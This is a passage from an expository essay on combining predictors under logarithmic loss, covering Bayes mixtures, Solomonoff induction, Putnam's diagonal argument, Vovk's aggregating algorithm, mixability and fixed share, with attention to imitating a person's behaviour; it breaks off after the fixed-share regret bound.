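# Mixing trained predictors with logarithmic loss guarantees, and what this offers for imitating people

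## Sequence prediction, logarithmic loss and the idea of dominance

Sequential prediction means giving a probability to each possible next item in a sequence, using only the items that came before. A weather forecaster does this day by day. A language model, the type of program behind chatbots, does it one word or word fragment at a time. A *predictor* is any fixed rule for doing this. When several predictors are available and nobody knows in advance which will suit the sequence, a common approach is to take a weighted average of their probabilities and, after each item, shift weight towards the predictors that gave that item a high probability. If there are N predictors with equal starting weights, the average does almost as well as the best of them on every possible sequence. Under a standard scoring rule called logarithmic loss, its total loss exceeds the best predictor's by at most log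 N.

One use for such a guarantee is imitating people. An *imitator* is a system that predicts what a particular person, the *demonstrator*, would do next and then does it, so errors in its predictions become errors in its actions. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, described an ideal predictor for any such task in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). It averages over every predictor that a computer program can express, and its loss exceeds that of each one by at most a fixed penalty. No computer can run this ideal predictor, but a computer can average over a finite pool of predictors. The open question is how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds for such a pool when the sequence is a person's behaviour.

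### Scoring predictions

A predictor completing the sentence "She drinks her tea with" might give probability 1/2 to "milk", 1/4 to "lemon", 1/8 to "sugar" and 1/8 to "honey". The *log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the word that occurs. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits, so it is 1 bit for "milk", 2 bits for "lemon", and 3 bits for "sugar" or "honey". Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A correct prediction made with certainty has zero loss. If a word occurs to which the predictor gave probability zero, the loss is infinite, and the total stays infinite however good the later predictions are.

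These losses are also message lengths. Suppose one person wants to tell another which word came next, using only the digits 0 and 1, and both know the predictor. They can agree on 0 for "milk", 10 for "lemon", 110 for "sugar" and 111 for "honey". No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where a word ends, and each codeword has as many digits as its word has bits of log loss. Probabilities that are not powers of 1/2 require rounding, but a good coding scheme spreads the rounding over the whole text, so the message length is within a few bits of the total log loss. A predictor with a lower total log loss therefore compresses the same text better.

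The probability that a predictor p gives to a whole sequence x is the product of the probabilities it gives to the items one after another. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total log loss is −log p(x). A predictor therefore amounts to a probability distribution over whole sequences. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines the *regret* of a predictor p relative to another predictor q as p's total loss minus q's on the same sequence. Under log loss, this is log(q(x)/p(x)). Regret is calculated on a sequence that actually occurred, without any assumption about how that sequence came about.

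Two further measures do assume a source. Let μ be the distribution from which the demonstrator's words come. The *KL divergence* from μ to p (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the expected extra log loss from predicting with p when the data come from μ:

D(μ‖p) = Σ μ(x) log( μ(x) / p(x) ), with the sum over all possible x.

Suppose that the four tea probabilities above are the true ones and that a uniform predictor gives each word 1/4. The uniform predictor's log loss is 2 bits every time, while the true distribution's averages 1.75 bits. The KL divergence is the difference, 0.25 bits. It is never negative, so no predictor can have a lower expected log loss than the true distribution. It is infinite when the predictor gives probability zero to something the source can produce. The divergence between two distributions over whole sequences equals the sum of the expected divergences of the individual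 predictions, as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) sets out.

*Hellinger distance* measures how far apart two distributions are and is always finite. Its square is Σ(√μ(a) − √p(a))², summed over the possible next items a, and cannot exceed 2. For the lazy tea predictor it is about 0.09. The KL divergence in nats is never smaller than the squared Hellinger distance (here it is 0.17), so a limit on total KL divergence also limits total squared Hellinger distance. This is useful for imitation because mixing limits log loss, while the imitator's behavior depends on how close its probabilities for each action are to the demonstrator's.

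### Mixtures and dominance

Give the components p₁, …, p_N of a pool positive prior weights w₁, …, w_N that sum to 1. The *Bayes mixture* is the weighted average of the probabilities that they give to whole sequences:

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(x)

A predictor, however, has to work one item at a time. The mixture's probability for the next item a, after the sequence x, is ξ(xa)/ξ(x), where xa is x with a added at the end. Since pᵢ(xa) equals pᵢ(x) times pᵢ(a | x), the probability that component i gives to a after x, this ratio becomes

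ξ(a | x) = Σᵢ [ wᵢ pᵢ(x) / ξ(x) ] · pᵢ(a | x)

The bracket is the *posterior weight* of component i, which is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data so far, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives a step-by-step update for these weights. After each symbol, the update multiplies each component's weight by the probability that component gave to the symbol, then divides by the mixture's probability for the symbol. By induction, the running weights equal the brackets, so averaging whole sequences gives the same distribution as averaging step by step with updated weights.

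For example, suppose someone orders tea with milk three days in a row. Component A assigns "milk" probability 0.8 each day, component B assigns it 0.5, and both start with weight 1/2.

| Day | Weight of A before the order | Mixture's probability for "milk" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.685 |
| 3 | 0.719 | 0.716 |

The numbers in the last column multiply to about 0.32, which is also the average of the two whole-sequence probabilities, 0.512 for A and 0.125 for B. The total loss is 0.97 bits for A, 3 bits for B and 1.65 bits for the mixture.

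*Dominance* follows at once from the definition of the mixture. The sum contains no negative terms, so it is at least as large as any single one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ pᵢ(x) for every component i and every sequence x

If we take the negative logarithm of both sides of this inequality, we get a limit on regret of log(1/wᵢ), which is log N when the weights are equal. In the tea example, the limit is 1 bit and the actual regret to A is 0.68 bits. Because wᵢ does not depend on the length of the sequence, the total regret to A would still be at most 1 bit after a million orders.

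The limit applies to totals. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture's predictions don't always converge to the right answer on sequences where some component's do. A stronger result holds when the data come from a component of the pool. Hutter shows that the expected total KL divergence from that component to the mixture is then at most ln(1/w), where w is the component's prior weight. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) concludes that the expected number of steps at which the squared Hellinger distance between the two reaches some level ε is at most (1/ε) ln(1/w). For a thousand equally weighted components and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 69 steps, however long the sequence runs.

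### Solomonoff's mixture

The argument for dominance does not require a finite pool. Every computable predictor has a program, and programs are finite strings, so we can number them all and give each a positive weight. Solomonoff based the weights on program length. In the usual modern form, a predictor gets a weight of about 2 to the power −K, where K is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of its shortest program on a fixed universal machine (a machine that can run any program).

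The regret of this mixture to any computable predictor is then at most about K bits. A predictor with a thousand-bit program can beat the mixture by at most roughly a thousand bits in total, whether the text is a page or a library. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the result in terms of probability for sequences that a program generates without randomness. The amounts by which the mixture's probability for the correct symbol falls short of 1 add up, over all time, to at most K ln 2, or about 693 for a thousand-bit program. Because this sum is finite, the shortfalls must shrink towards zero.

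The constants depend on the choice of universal machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that on an oddly designed machine, "ten zeros and then ones for ever" can have a shorter program than "zeros for ever", and the mixture will then give the odd continuation a higher probability. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, which limits the effect on total loss but doesn't ensure good predictions from a short record.

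### Why an imitator would want this guarantee

Nobody has a formula for how a given person answers letters. A designer who picks a family of models to predict the answers may pick one that leaves out whatever makes the person distinctive. Solomonoff's mixture would remove the need to pick a family, as long as some program, however complicated, predicts the person well.

Sterkenburg separates two readings of this promise. The first is that if the sequence has a computable source, the mixture's probabilities converge to those of the source. The second is that if any other computable method achieves low loss, so does the mixture, whatever the source of the sequence. The second reading suits imitation better, because it is hard to settle whether human conduct has a computable source, but any rival imitator that an engineer could build is a program and is therefore in the pool.

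Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* contains the result closest to imitation, which concerns a series of questions paired with answers. If the answers come from a probabilistic rule with a description of k bits, the squared differences between the rule's probabilities and the mixture's, summed over every symbol of every answer, have an expected total below k ln 2. When the answers are a person's, this is very nearly a theorem about imitating that person in conversation.

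Solomonoff considered an objection to the theorem. If a system answers algebra questions until its errors are small, and the questions then turn to linguistics, its errors would seem likely to grow. He answered that a rule able to handle both subjects has a longer description, so k is larger and allows many errors just after the switch. This is consistent with the theorem but makes it less useful for imitation, since the errors may cluster where the demonstrator meets something new. For a description detailed enough to predict a whole person, k could also easily exceed the number of bits in any record of that person's behaviour, in which case the limit on errors excludes very little.

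### Putnam's diagonal argument

A more basic obstacle is that neither Solomonoff's mixture nor any other method that matches its guarantee is computable. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who directed it in 1963 at Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to set formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg reconstructs it as an argument that no method can meet two requirements for adequacy, which are to eventually pick up every computable pattern and to be computable itself.

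Take any computable predictor p for sequences of 0s and 1s, and build a sequence D against it.

1. Run p before any symbol has appeared. One of the two symbols has probability 1/2 or less. Write that symbol down, or 0 if there is a tie.
2. Run p on everything written so far, and again write down the symbol with probability 1/2 or less.
3. Repeat step 2 without end.

The recipe only runs p and compares its output with 1/2, so a program can carry it out, and D is a computable sequence. On D, the loss of p is at least 1 bit at every step, so it is at least n bits after n symbols. A second predictor that runs the recipe and gives probability 1 to the symbol it selects is also computable, and its total loss on D is zero. The regret of p relative to this second predictor is therefore at least n bits after n symbols. If p dominated the second predictor, this regret would stay below a constant, so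 p does not dominate it.

Sequences of this sort can be simple. Neth observes that for a predictor that always gives each symbol probability 1/2, the recipe produces only zeros. The recipe also produces a simple sequence for a predictor that learns from frequencies. Suppose it gives the symbol 1 a probability of (ones so far + 1) divided by (symbols so far + 2). This probability starts at 1/2, so the first symbol is 0. It then drops to 1/3, so the next symbol is 1. It returns to 1/2, which gives 0, then falls to 2/5, which gives 1. The result is the alternating sequence 0101…

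Adding the rival D to the pool gives a new mixture that dominates D, but the new mixture is also computable, so the same construction produces another sequence on which it fails. Solomonoff's mixture dominates every computable predictor, so it cannot be computable itself. Sterkenburg relates this problem to the fact that no program can list all and only the computable distributions.

Leonid Levin, who gave Solomonoff's idea its rigorous form, got around this by enlarging the class to include distributions that a program can only approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value, and whose probabilities may sum to less than 1. A program can list this larger class, and the class contains mixtures that dominate all its members. But a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and Sterkenburg proves that these ratios cannot be approximated from below. If they could, a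 program could write 1s until the rising estimate for another 1 passed 1/2, then write a single 0, and start again. Each wait would end, because the mixture's probability for another 1 would approach 1 if the 1s continued for ever. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the mixture would infinitely often give more than half its probability to the wrong symbol, which contradicts its guarantee on computable sequences. The predictions can therefore be computed only by a procedure whose estimates eventually converge, with no indication along the way of how close they are.

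Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications* include the statement, from 2009, that the incomputability of his mixture "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction", since one can approximate it. Neth replies that any approximation someone can run is a computable predictor and so has its own diagonal sequence. Two such approximations may also disagree forever, however much evidence they share. Sterkenburg adds that for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a cut-off under which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's mixture, so the advice to approximate rules out no computable predictor.

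These replies refute the claim that an approximation inherits universality, but they do not show that approximations predict badly in practice. The recipe tailors D to one predictor, and a demonstrator doing ordinary tasks has no reason to follow it. A person who could see the imitator's forecasts and wanted to defy them would have a reason.

### The retreat to a finite pool

Putnam thought that ordinary science escaped his argument. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each point they accept the earliest one proposed that fits the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, scientists eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg denies that this gives science an advantage over Bayesian methods, because in both cases success depends on which hypotheses are supplied, and the method does not supply them.

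A finite pool makes this dependence explicit, because someone has to choose its N computable predictors. The mixture is computable, since each step requires only the predictors' N probabilities, a weighted sum and an update of the weights. It dominates each component with a factor of 1/N, so with a pool of 1,024 its total logarithmic loss is at most 10 bits more than that of any component. Putnam's recipe still yields a sequence on which the mixture does badly, but no component's loss on that sequence is more than 10 bits lower. The mixture is no longer guaranteed to match every computable predictor, and the pool may not contain a predictor that resembles the demonstrator.

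Hutter shows that the guarantee also holds for some sources outside the pool. The source can be a weighted average of the components' distributions over whole sequences, or it can merely be close to one component. In the second case, if the KL divergence from the source μ to that component over the whole sequence is at most c nats, the mixture's expected extra loss compared with μ is at most ln(1/w) + c.

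The second condition is harder to meet than it looks when imitating people, because c covers the entire sequence, not just a single prediction. Suppose the best of 1,024 components predicts a person's writing with an average excess loss of 0.01 bits per word. Over 100,000 words, that adds up to 1,000 bits, far more than the 10 bits added by not knowing which component is best.

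## How the mixture is computed and why it loses at most log N

In the tea example, the mixture multiplied each component's weight by the probability that component had given to the order that came. This update is a case of the *aggregating algorithm*, which Vladimir Vovk introduced in 1990 in *Aggregating strategies*. The algorithm covers both Bayes' rule and the Weighted Majority Algorithm, a voting scheme for yes-or-no predictions by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* credits the analysis of the log-loss case to a 1988 paper by DeSantis and colleagues. The general algorithm works for some ways of scoring predictions and fails for others, and comparing them shows which property of log loss keeps the regret to at most log N on sequences of any length.

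### The aggregating algorithm

The algorithm needs a prior weight for each component and a positive *learning rate* η (eta), which controls how fast the weights change in response to losses. Each round has four steps.

1. Every component announces its prediction for the next symbol.
2. For each symbol x that could come next, the algorithm calculates a target loss g(x) from the losses ℓᵢ(x) that the components would have if x occurred and from their current weights vᵢ:

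   g(x) = −(1/η) ln Σᵢ vᵢ exp(−η ℓᵢ(x))

3. The algorithm announces a prediction whose own loss would be at most g(x), whichever x occurs.
4. The symbol occurs. The algorithm multiplies each component's weight by exp(−η × its loss) and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

After any number of rounds, a component's weight is therefore proportional to its prior weight times exp(−η × its total past loss).

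Step 3 is the difficult one because the algorithm has to beat the weighted average of the components' losses for every possible symbol at once. The target is never higher than this average, and it is lower whenever the components' losses differ. For example, if two equally weighted components would lose 0 and 1, their average loss is 0.5, but with η = 1 the target is 0.38. There may be no permitted prediction with exactly the target losses, so Vovk (1999), in *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies*, calls the list of targets a "pseudoprediction". A further rule, the substitution function, turns it into a permitted prediction.

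### Mixability and the case of log loss

A loss function is *η-mixable* if step 3 is always possible, whatever the components' predictions and weights. Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014) state the main theorem in *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* and credit it to Vovk. If the loss is η-mixable and the N components start with equal weights, the algorithm's total loss exceeds that of any component by at most (ln N)/η, on every sequence and after any number of rounds. Conversely, if a loss function isn't mixable for any η, no method of combining predictions can keep the regret below a constant.

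Under log loss, exp(−loss) is just the probability that the component gave to the symbol. With η = 1 the target becomes

g(x) = −ln Σᵢ vᵢ pᵢ(x)

which is the log loss of the weighted average of the components' probabilities. The average meets every target exactly, and it is the only prediction that meets them all, because any other distribution gives some symbol a lower probability than the average does. Step 4 multiplies each weight by the probability that the component gave to the symbol that occurred, which is Bayes' rule. So with log loss and η = 1, the aggregating algorithm is the Bayes mixture, and its regret is at most ln N nats.

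No η above 1 works, although a larger η would give a smaller limit. With such an η, step 3 would require a probability of at least (Σᵢ vᵢ pᵢ(x)^η)^(1/η) for each symbol x, and these minimum probabilities add up to more than 1 whenever components with positive weight disagree.

For most other losses, a plain average of the components' probabilities isn't the right prediction. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, tested this by converting bookmakers' odds into probabilities, using eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches and four for 10,087 tennis matches. They scored the forecasts by Brier loss, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the result (1 for the outcome that happened, 0 for the others). Brier loss is 1-mixable, so the limits on regret are ln 8, about 2.08, for football and ln 4, about 1.39, for tennis. The aggregating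 algorithm stayed within both limits and came fairly close to the one for tennis. A simpler method that took the plain weighted average, and whose own guarantee for tennis is four times looser, exceeded the tennis limit.

### Proof of the bound

The general proof keeps track of a single quantity. Let Lᵢ be component i's total loss so far, and define

W = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−η Lᵢ)

Before the first symbol, every Lᵢ is zero and W is 1. The current weight of component i is wᵢ exp(−η Lᵢ)/W. If we put these weights into the formula for the target, the sum inside the logarithm becomes the new value of W divided by the old one. In each round, then,

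algorithm's loss ≤ −(1/η) ln(W after the round / W before it)

Now add up these inequalities over T rounds. Each intermediate value of W appears once on top of a fraction and once underneath, so it cancels. (Sums that collapse in this way are said to telescope.) What remains is

algorithm's total loss ≤ −(1/η) ln W, with W taken after round T

W is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as the single term wᵢ exp(−η Lᵢ). Substituting that term gives

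algorithm's total loss ≤ Lᵢ + (1/η) ln(1/wᵢ)

With equal weights the last part is (ln N)/η.

Under log loss with η = 1, W is the probability ξ(x) that the mixture assigns to the whole sequence. W is at least as large as any single term in its sum, which is the dominance property.

The same proof covers unequal priors. The mixture loses at most 0.69 nats more than a component with prior weight 1/2, and at most 6.9 nats more than one with prior weight 1/1,000. A designer can therefore add a thousand speculative components and still keep the bound tight for a favoured one by giving it a large prior weight. Vovk extends the bound from single components to groups. If components with a combined prior weight of p each have a total loss of at most L, the mixture's log loss is at most L + ln(1/p). For example, if 100 out of 1,000 equally weighted components are near-copies of one good predictor, the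 mixture loses at most ln 10, about 2.3 nats, more than the worst of those copies. The bound would be the same in a pool of any size where the copies held a tenth of the prior weight.

Other ways of updating the weights also give constant regret. The weights after step 4 minimise the weighted average loss on the latest symbol plus 1/η times the KL divergence from the new weights to the old, which penalises abrupt changes. *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (Reid, Williamson and colleagues, 2014) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance and shows that the sum still telescopes. *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* (Mhammedi and Williamson, 2018) proves that the KL version has the lowest guaranteed regret in this family, so the alternatives have no advantage if the worst case is what matters.

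### A worked example

Three predictors, A, B and C, start with equal weights. A gives probability 0.9 to each of the five symbols that occur, B gives 0.6 and C gives 0.2.

| Symbol | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Mixture's probability | Mixture's loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.568 |
| 2 | 0.529 | 0.353 | 0.118 | 0.712 | 0.340 |
| 3 | 0.669 | 0.298 | 0.033 | 0.788 | 0.239 |
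| 4 | 0.765 | 0.227 | 0.008 | 0.826 | 0.191 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.849 | 0.163 |

The mixture loses 1.50 nats in total. A loses 0.53 in total (0.105 per symbol), B loses 2.55 and C loses 8.05. The mixture's regret to A is therefore 0.97 nats, below the limit of ln 3 = 1.10. Nearly half of this regret comes from the first symbol, when the three predictors still have equal weights.

Under log loss, the regret to a component also equals the logarithm of the ratio of its current weight to its prior weight. After the fifth symbol, A's weight is 0.883, so the regret to A is ln(0.883 ÷ 0.333) = 0.97. Since a weight cannot exceed 1, the regret cannot exceed ln 3. If A kept predicting equally well forever, the mixture would lose only another 0.12 nats to it in total.

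The prior noticeably affects the regret on a sequence this short. If A starts with weight 0.8 and B and C with 0.1 each, the regret to A falls to 0.21 nats, against a limit of 0.22. If A starts with 0.1, B with 0.6 and C with 0.3, the regret rises to 1.72, against a limit of 2.30.

### Whether log N can be improved

No method can guarantee a loss less than log N above the best predictor's for every pool of N predictors. Suppose one predictor gives probability 1 to someone taking milk in their tea, another to lemon, another to sugar and another to honey. However a forecaster divides its probability among the four options, at least one gets 1/4 or less. If the person takes that one, the forecaster loses at least log 4, while the predictor that gave it probability 1 loses nothing. The same argument works for any N and applies to every forecaster, including those that use no weights.

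A theorem by Chris Watkins, which Vovk and Zhdanov prove in an appendix, extends this to other mixable losses. If η is the largest value for which the loss is η-mixable, (ln N)/η is the best possible constant for every pool size N. Vovk had already shown that no strategy can beat this constant once the pool is large enough. If some strategy kept the regret to at most a < (ln N)/η for a particular N, one could divide N² components into N groups of N, apply the strategy within each group, and then apply it to the N results. The regret would be at most 2a, which is still below (ln N²)/η. Repeating this construction would give a strategy that beats the constant for arbitrarily large pools, which contradicts Vovk's result.

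For a particular pool the worst case may be milder, since components usually agree to some extent. Yuri Shtarkov found the exact value in 1987, and Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts*, restate it. For sequences of a fixed length T, take the highest probability that any component gives to each possible sequence, and add these maxima together:

S = Σₓ maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

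The smallest regret any forecaster can guarantee is log S. *Normalised maximum likelihood* achieves this by giving each sequence x the probability maxᵢ pᵢ(x)/S, so its regret to the best component is exactly log S on every sequence. Because probabilities sum to 1, any other forecaster must give some sequence a lower probability, and its regret on that sequence is higher than log S. S is at most N, since each maximum is no larger than the sum of all the components' probabilities for that sequence. It equals N only when no two components give positive probability to the same sequence, as with the four tea predictors.

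Suppose the symbols are 0 and 1, and the three predictors in the pool, A, B and C, always give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to a 1. Adding up the maxima for the 32 sequences of length five gives S = 2.23, so the best guarantee is 0.80 nats. The equally weighted mixture had a regret of 0.97 on five 1s, so it isn't quite optimal for this pool. As sequences get longer, S approaches 3 and the best guarantee approaches ln 3, because a long sequence that is typical of one predictor is very improbable under the other two.

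Shtarkov's forecaster is hard to use for a long text because it needs to know the length T in advance and every component's probability for every sequence that might have occurred. For 100 binary symbols, there are about 10³⁰ such sequences. The mixture needs only each component's probabilities for the next symbol, and in the five-symbol example it gives up at most 0.3 nats in exchange.

*Online Prediction For Streaming Observational Data* (2025) describes a weighted form, which multiplies each component's probability by its prior weight, then takes the maximum and normalises. The weighted maxima sum to at most 1, so this forecaster's regret to component i is again at most log(1/wᵢ).

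### What the theorem does not assume

The proof uses only the probabilities the components assigned to the symbols that occurred, so it doesn't assume a true distribution behind the sequence. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009) describes the setting as a game in which an opponent called Reality chooses each outcome after seeing the forecasts. Reality can make the mixture's loss large but cannot push its regret above ln N, even by picking outcomes to hurt the mixture. Successive symbols don't have to be independent either, so the bound still holds when a person's choices depend on mood, habit or what they wrote the week before.

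Computing the mixture also doesn't require knowing how its components work. Vovk and Zhdanov's test used only the odds that bookmakers published. A component can be a formula, a neural network or a committee, and it can keep learning as the sequence unfolds, because the proof uses only the numbers it announces before each symbol. If a component retrains every night, the guarantee compares the mixture with the component as it was on each day.

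Components may also use side information. When the task is to predict a person's replies to letters, every component can take the text of each incoming letter as input. Liu and colleagues extend Shtarkov's result to this case and allow later inputs to depend on earlier outcomes, as when a reply affects the next letter. The exact minimax regret is then the logarithm of a similar sum of maxima, taken for the worst possible arrangement of inputs. For a pool of N components, that sum is still at most N, so the minimax regret is still at most log N.

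Some components may predict well on only part of the material. Chernov and Vovk allow a component to abstain at any step, and prove that the mixture's regret against it, over the steps at which it did predict, is at most (ln N)/η. Under log loss this requires only a small change to the algorithm. The mixture averages over the components active at each step, updates only their weights, and rescales those weights so that their total stays the same. A component that models only someone's business letters can then be pooled with others that model the whole correspondence, and the mixture will predict the business letters nearly as well as that component does.

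Every active component must supply its probabilities before each symbol appears, so all of them have to run at every step. The guarantee is relative to a single component used for the whole sequence, so a competitor that switches between components partway through can beat the mixture by more than log N.

### Zero probabilities

A component that gives probability zero to a symbol that then occurs has infinite loss, and Bayes' rule sets its weight to zero, where it stays. The bound still holds for all the other components, and it holds trivially for the eliminated one. But the mixture can incur a large loss when a component is eliminated. Suppose a component with weight 0.999 gives zero to a rare word, and the only other component gives it 1/1,000. The mixture's probability for the word is one in a million, a loss of 13.8 nats, and from then on the mixture must rely on the component that had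 been the worse of the two.

If every component gives zero probability to what happens, the mixture does too. Its loss is then infinite, and the next update would divide zero by zero. The theorem is still true but useless, because it only bounds the mixture's loss relative to the best component's, which is also infinite. Sterkenburg notes that this problem cannot arise in a pool containing all computable predictors, because some of them give positive probability to whatever happens. It can arise in a finite pool unless someone designs the pool to prevent it.

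One way to keep the mixture's loss finite is to add a component that spreads its probability evenly over all symbols. But if every other component gives probability zero to a symbol that occurs, their weights fall to zero and the mixture predicts uniformly from then on. It is better to replace each component's probability p for each symbol with (1 − ε)p + ε/V, where V is the number of possible symbols and ε is small. This raises a component's loss by at most about ε nats per symbol. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a text of 100,000 words and ε = 0.00001, a component's total loss rises by at most about 1 nat, and its loss on any single word is at most about 22.3 nats. No component's weight falls to zero, so one that failed on a rare word can regain its weight.

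### Losses that cannot become infinite

For a yes-or-no event, square loss is (y − p)², where p is the probability given to "yes" and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike log loss, it never exceeds 1, and it is 2-mixable, so the regret is at most ½ ln N. But it is too lenient about small errors. *The fundamental nature of the log loss function* (Vovk, 2015) shows that if a prediction algorithm is optimal for a sequence under log loss, it is also optimal under square loss and every other computable mixable loss for which honest probabilities minimise the expected loss, though the reverse is false. "Optimal" here means that an ideal, uncomputable predictor beats the algorithm by no more than a constant.

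In a simplified version of Vovk's counterexample, a predictor gives probability 1/(t + 1)^0.75 on day t to something that a person never does. Its total square loss never exceeds 1.62, but its total log loss reaches about 123 nats after a million days and grows without limit. The difference is serious for an imitator that acts on its predictions, because the expected number of times it does what the person never does also grows without limit. Vovk adds that the disagreement between the two losses disappears if all predictions stay between ε and 1 − ε for some fixed ε.

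Chernov and Vovk describe another method, *defensive forecasting*, which produces a single series of forecasts with a log-loss regret of at most ln(2N) and a square-loss regret of at most ½ ln(2N). Adding the square-loss guarantee raises the log-loss bound by only about 0.7 nats, from ln N to ln(2N).

Unlike square loss, absolute loss, |y − p|, isn't mixable for any η. If two equally weighted components forecast 0 and 1, step 3 of the algorithm sets a target of −(1/η) ln((1 + e^(−η))/2) for each outcome, which is below 1/2 for every positive η. A forecast p loses p if the outcome is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1. These losses sum to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more and exceeds the target. Under square loss, a forecast of 1/2 loses only 1/4 either way, which is within the target of 0.28 for η = 2. *The Geometry of Mixability* (Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson, 2023) explains the difference by curvature.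 If we plot the loss under one outcome against the loss under the other, mixable losses trace a curve that bends enough compared with the curve for log loss, whereas absolute loss traces a straight line.

With the same two components, the regret under absolute loss can grow in proportion to √T. If the outcomes are T tosses of a fair coin, any forecaster has an expected loss of T/2. One component's loss is the number of 1s and the other's is the number of 0s, and the smaller of these is on average about 0.4√T below T/2. So on at least one sequence the forecaster's regret is at least about 0.4√T, which is 40 after 10,000 tosses and 400 after a million. Reid and colleagues report that a variant of the aggregating algorithm keeps the regret below a constant times √T for a wider class of losses that includes this one, so the regret need not grow faster than √T.

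The guarantee becomes weaker still if the forecaster must name one outcome instead of giving probabilities. With two components that always disagree, an opponent can make the forecaster wrong every time, while one of the components is right at least half the time, so no rule can guarantee fewer than twice the mistakes of the best component. In Vovk's analysis of this game, the aggregating algorithm with η = 1 makes at most about 2.63 times as many mistakes as the best component, plus 2.63 ln N.

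## Competing with changing components and with weighted combinations

The Bayes mixture stays within log N of its best component but can never beat it. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) explains that the probability the mixture gives to a sequence is an average of the components' probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A competitor that changes components partway through, or averages their predictions with fixed weights at every step, can do much better than any single component.

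### How one component takes over

Under Bayes' rule, the ratio of two components' weights grows by a factor of e for every nat by which one's total loss is lower than the other's. Suppose component A's loss averages 0.01 nats per token less than B's (a token is the word or word fragment that a language model predicts at each step). This advantage is small, since A's probabilities for the tokens that occur are typically only 1% higher. But after 10,000 tokens A's total loss is 100 nats lower, and the odds in its favour are e^100, or about 10⁴³ to 1. From then on, the mixture's predictions are practically identical to A's.

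This helps when A is the better predictor of everything. If A is the demonstrator's own distribution, for example, any weight on other components makes the predictions worse. But concentration hurts when the components are good at different things. Suppose A leads by 0.05 nats per token on business correspondence, which makes up nine-tenths of a person's writing, and B leads by 0.35 nats on private letters, which make up the rest. A's average lead is again 0.01 nats, so after 10,000 tokens B has almost no weight, and the mixture predicts the private letters about as badly as A does. Using B for the private letters and A for everything else would have reduced the total loss by 350 nats.

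### The catch-up phenomenon

The best component can also change as the record grows. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) gives an example in which two simple models predict Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. The first-order Markov model uses only the preceding character, and the second-order model uses the preceding two. Neither is trained on English beforehand, and both learn the frequencies as they go.

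The second-order model has many more frequencies to learn, so it predicts worse than the first-order model for about the first 100,000 characters and falls some 40,000 bits behind. After that it predicts better, but it doesn't catch up until about character 310,000. The Bayes mixture follows the first-order model until then, so for about 210,000 characters it relies on the worse predictor and loses an average of 0.19 bits per character more than the second-order model.

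The log N bound holds throughout, since the mixture's total loss is never more than 1 bit above the lower of the two models' totals. But by character 310,000, a competitor that switched models at character 100,000 would have a total loss 40,000 bits lower than that of either model or the mixture.

Van Erven and colleagues call this the *catch-up phenomenon*. They describe the example as an illustration with two very crude models, but argue that the pattern is common in real data. It would be likely in a pool for imitating a person, because a component with few adjustable parameters can adapt to someone after a handful of letters, while a more flexible one may need hundreds before it becomes more accurate.

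### Fixed share

One way to compete with such changes is to treat every *schedule*, a list of which component to use at each token, as a single predictor. A Bayes mixture over schedules then has regret to each schedule of at most the logarithm of 1 over that schedule's prior weight.

With N components and T tokens there are N^T schedules, so giving them equal prior weights guarantees only that the regret is at most T ln N. No method can guarantee less against every schedule. When each component is certain of a different symbol, as with the four tea predictors, an opponent can make any forecaster lose at least ln N at every token, while some schedule loses nothing. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (2022) gives the same argument for investments. A designer therefore has to favour some schedules, usually those with few switches.

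Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth did this with *fixed share*, in *Tracking the best expert* (1998). Koolen and de Rooij describe its prior as a random process that draws the first component with equal probability. Before each later token, the process draws a new component with a small probability α, the *switching rate*, and otherwise keeps the current one. The next component depends only on the current one, so the algorithm doesn't have to list the schedules. It stores one weight per component and repeats three steps.

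1. Predict with the weighted average of the components' probabilities.
2. When the token occurs, update the weights by Bayes' rule.
3. Replace each weight v with (1 − α)v + α/N.

Setting α = 0 gives the Bayes mixture, and α = 1 gives an equal average that never learns. For a schedule with m segments, and so m − 1 switches, the logarithm of the prior weight gives

regret ≤ m ln N + (m − 1) ln(1/α) + (T − m) ln(1/(1 − α))

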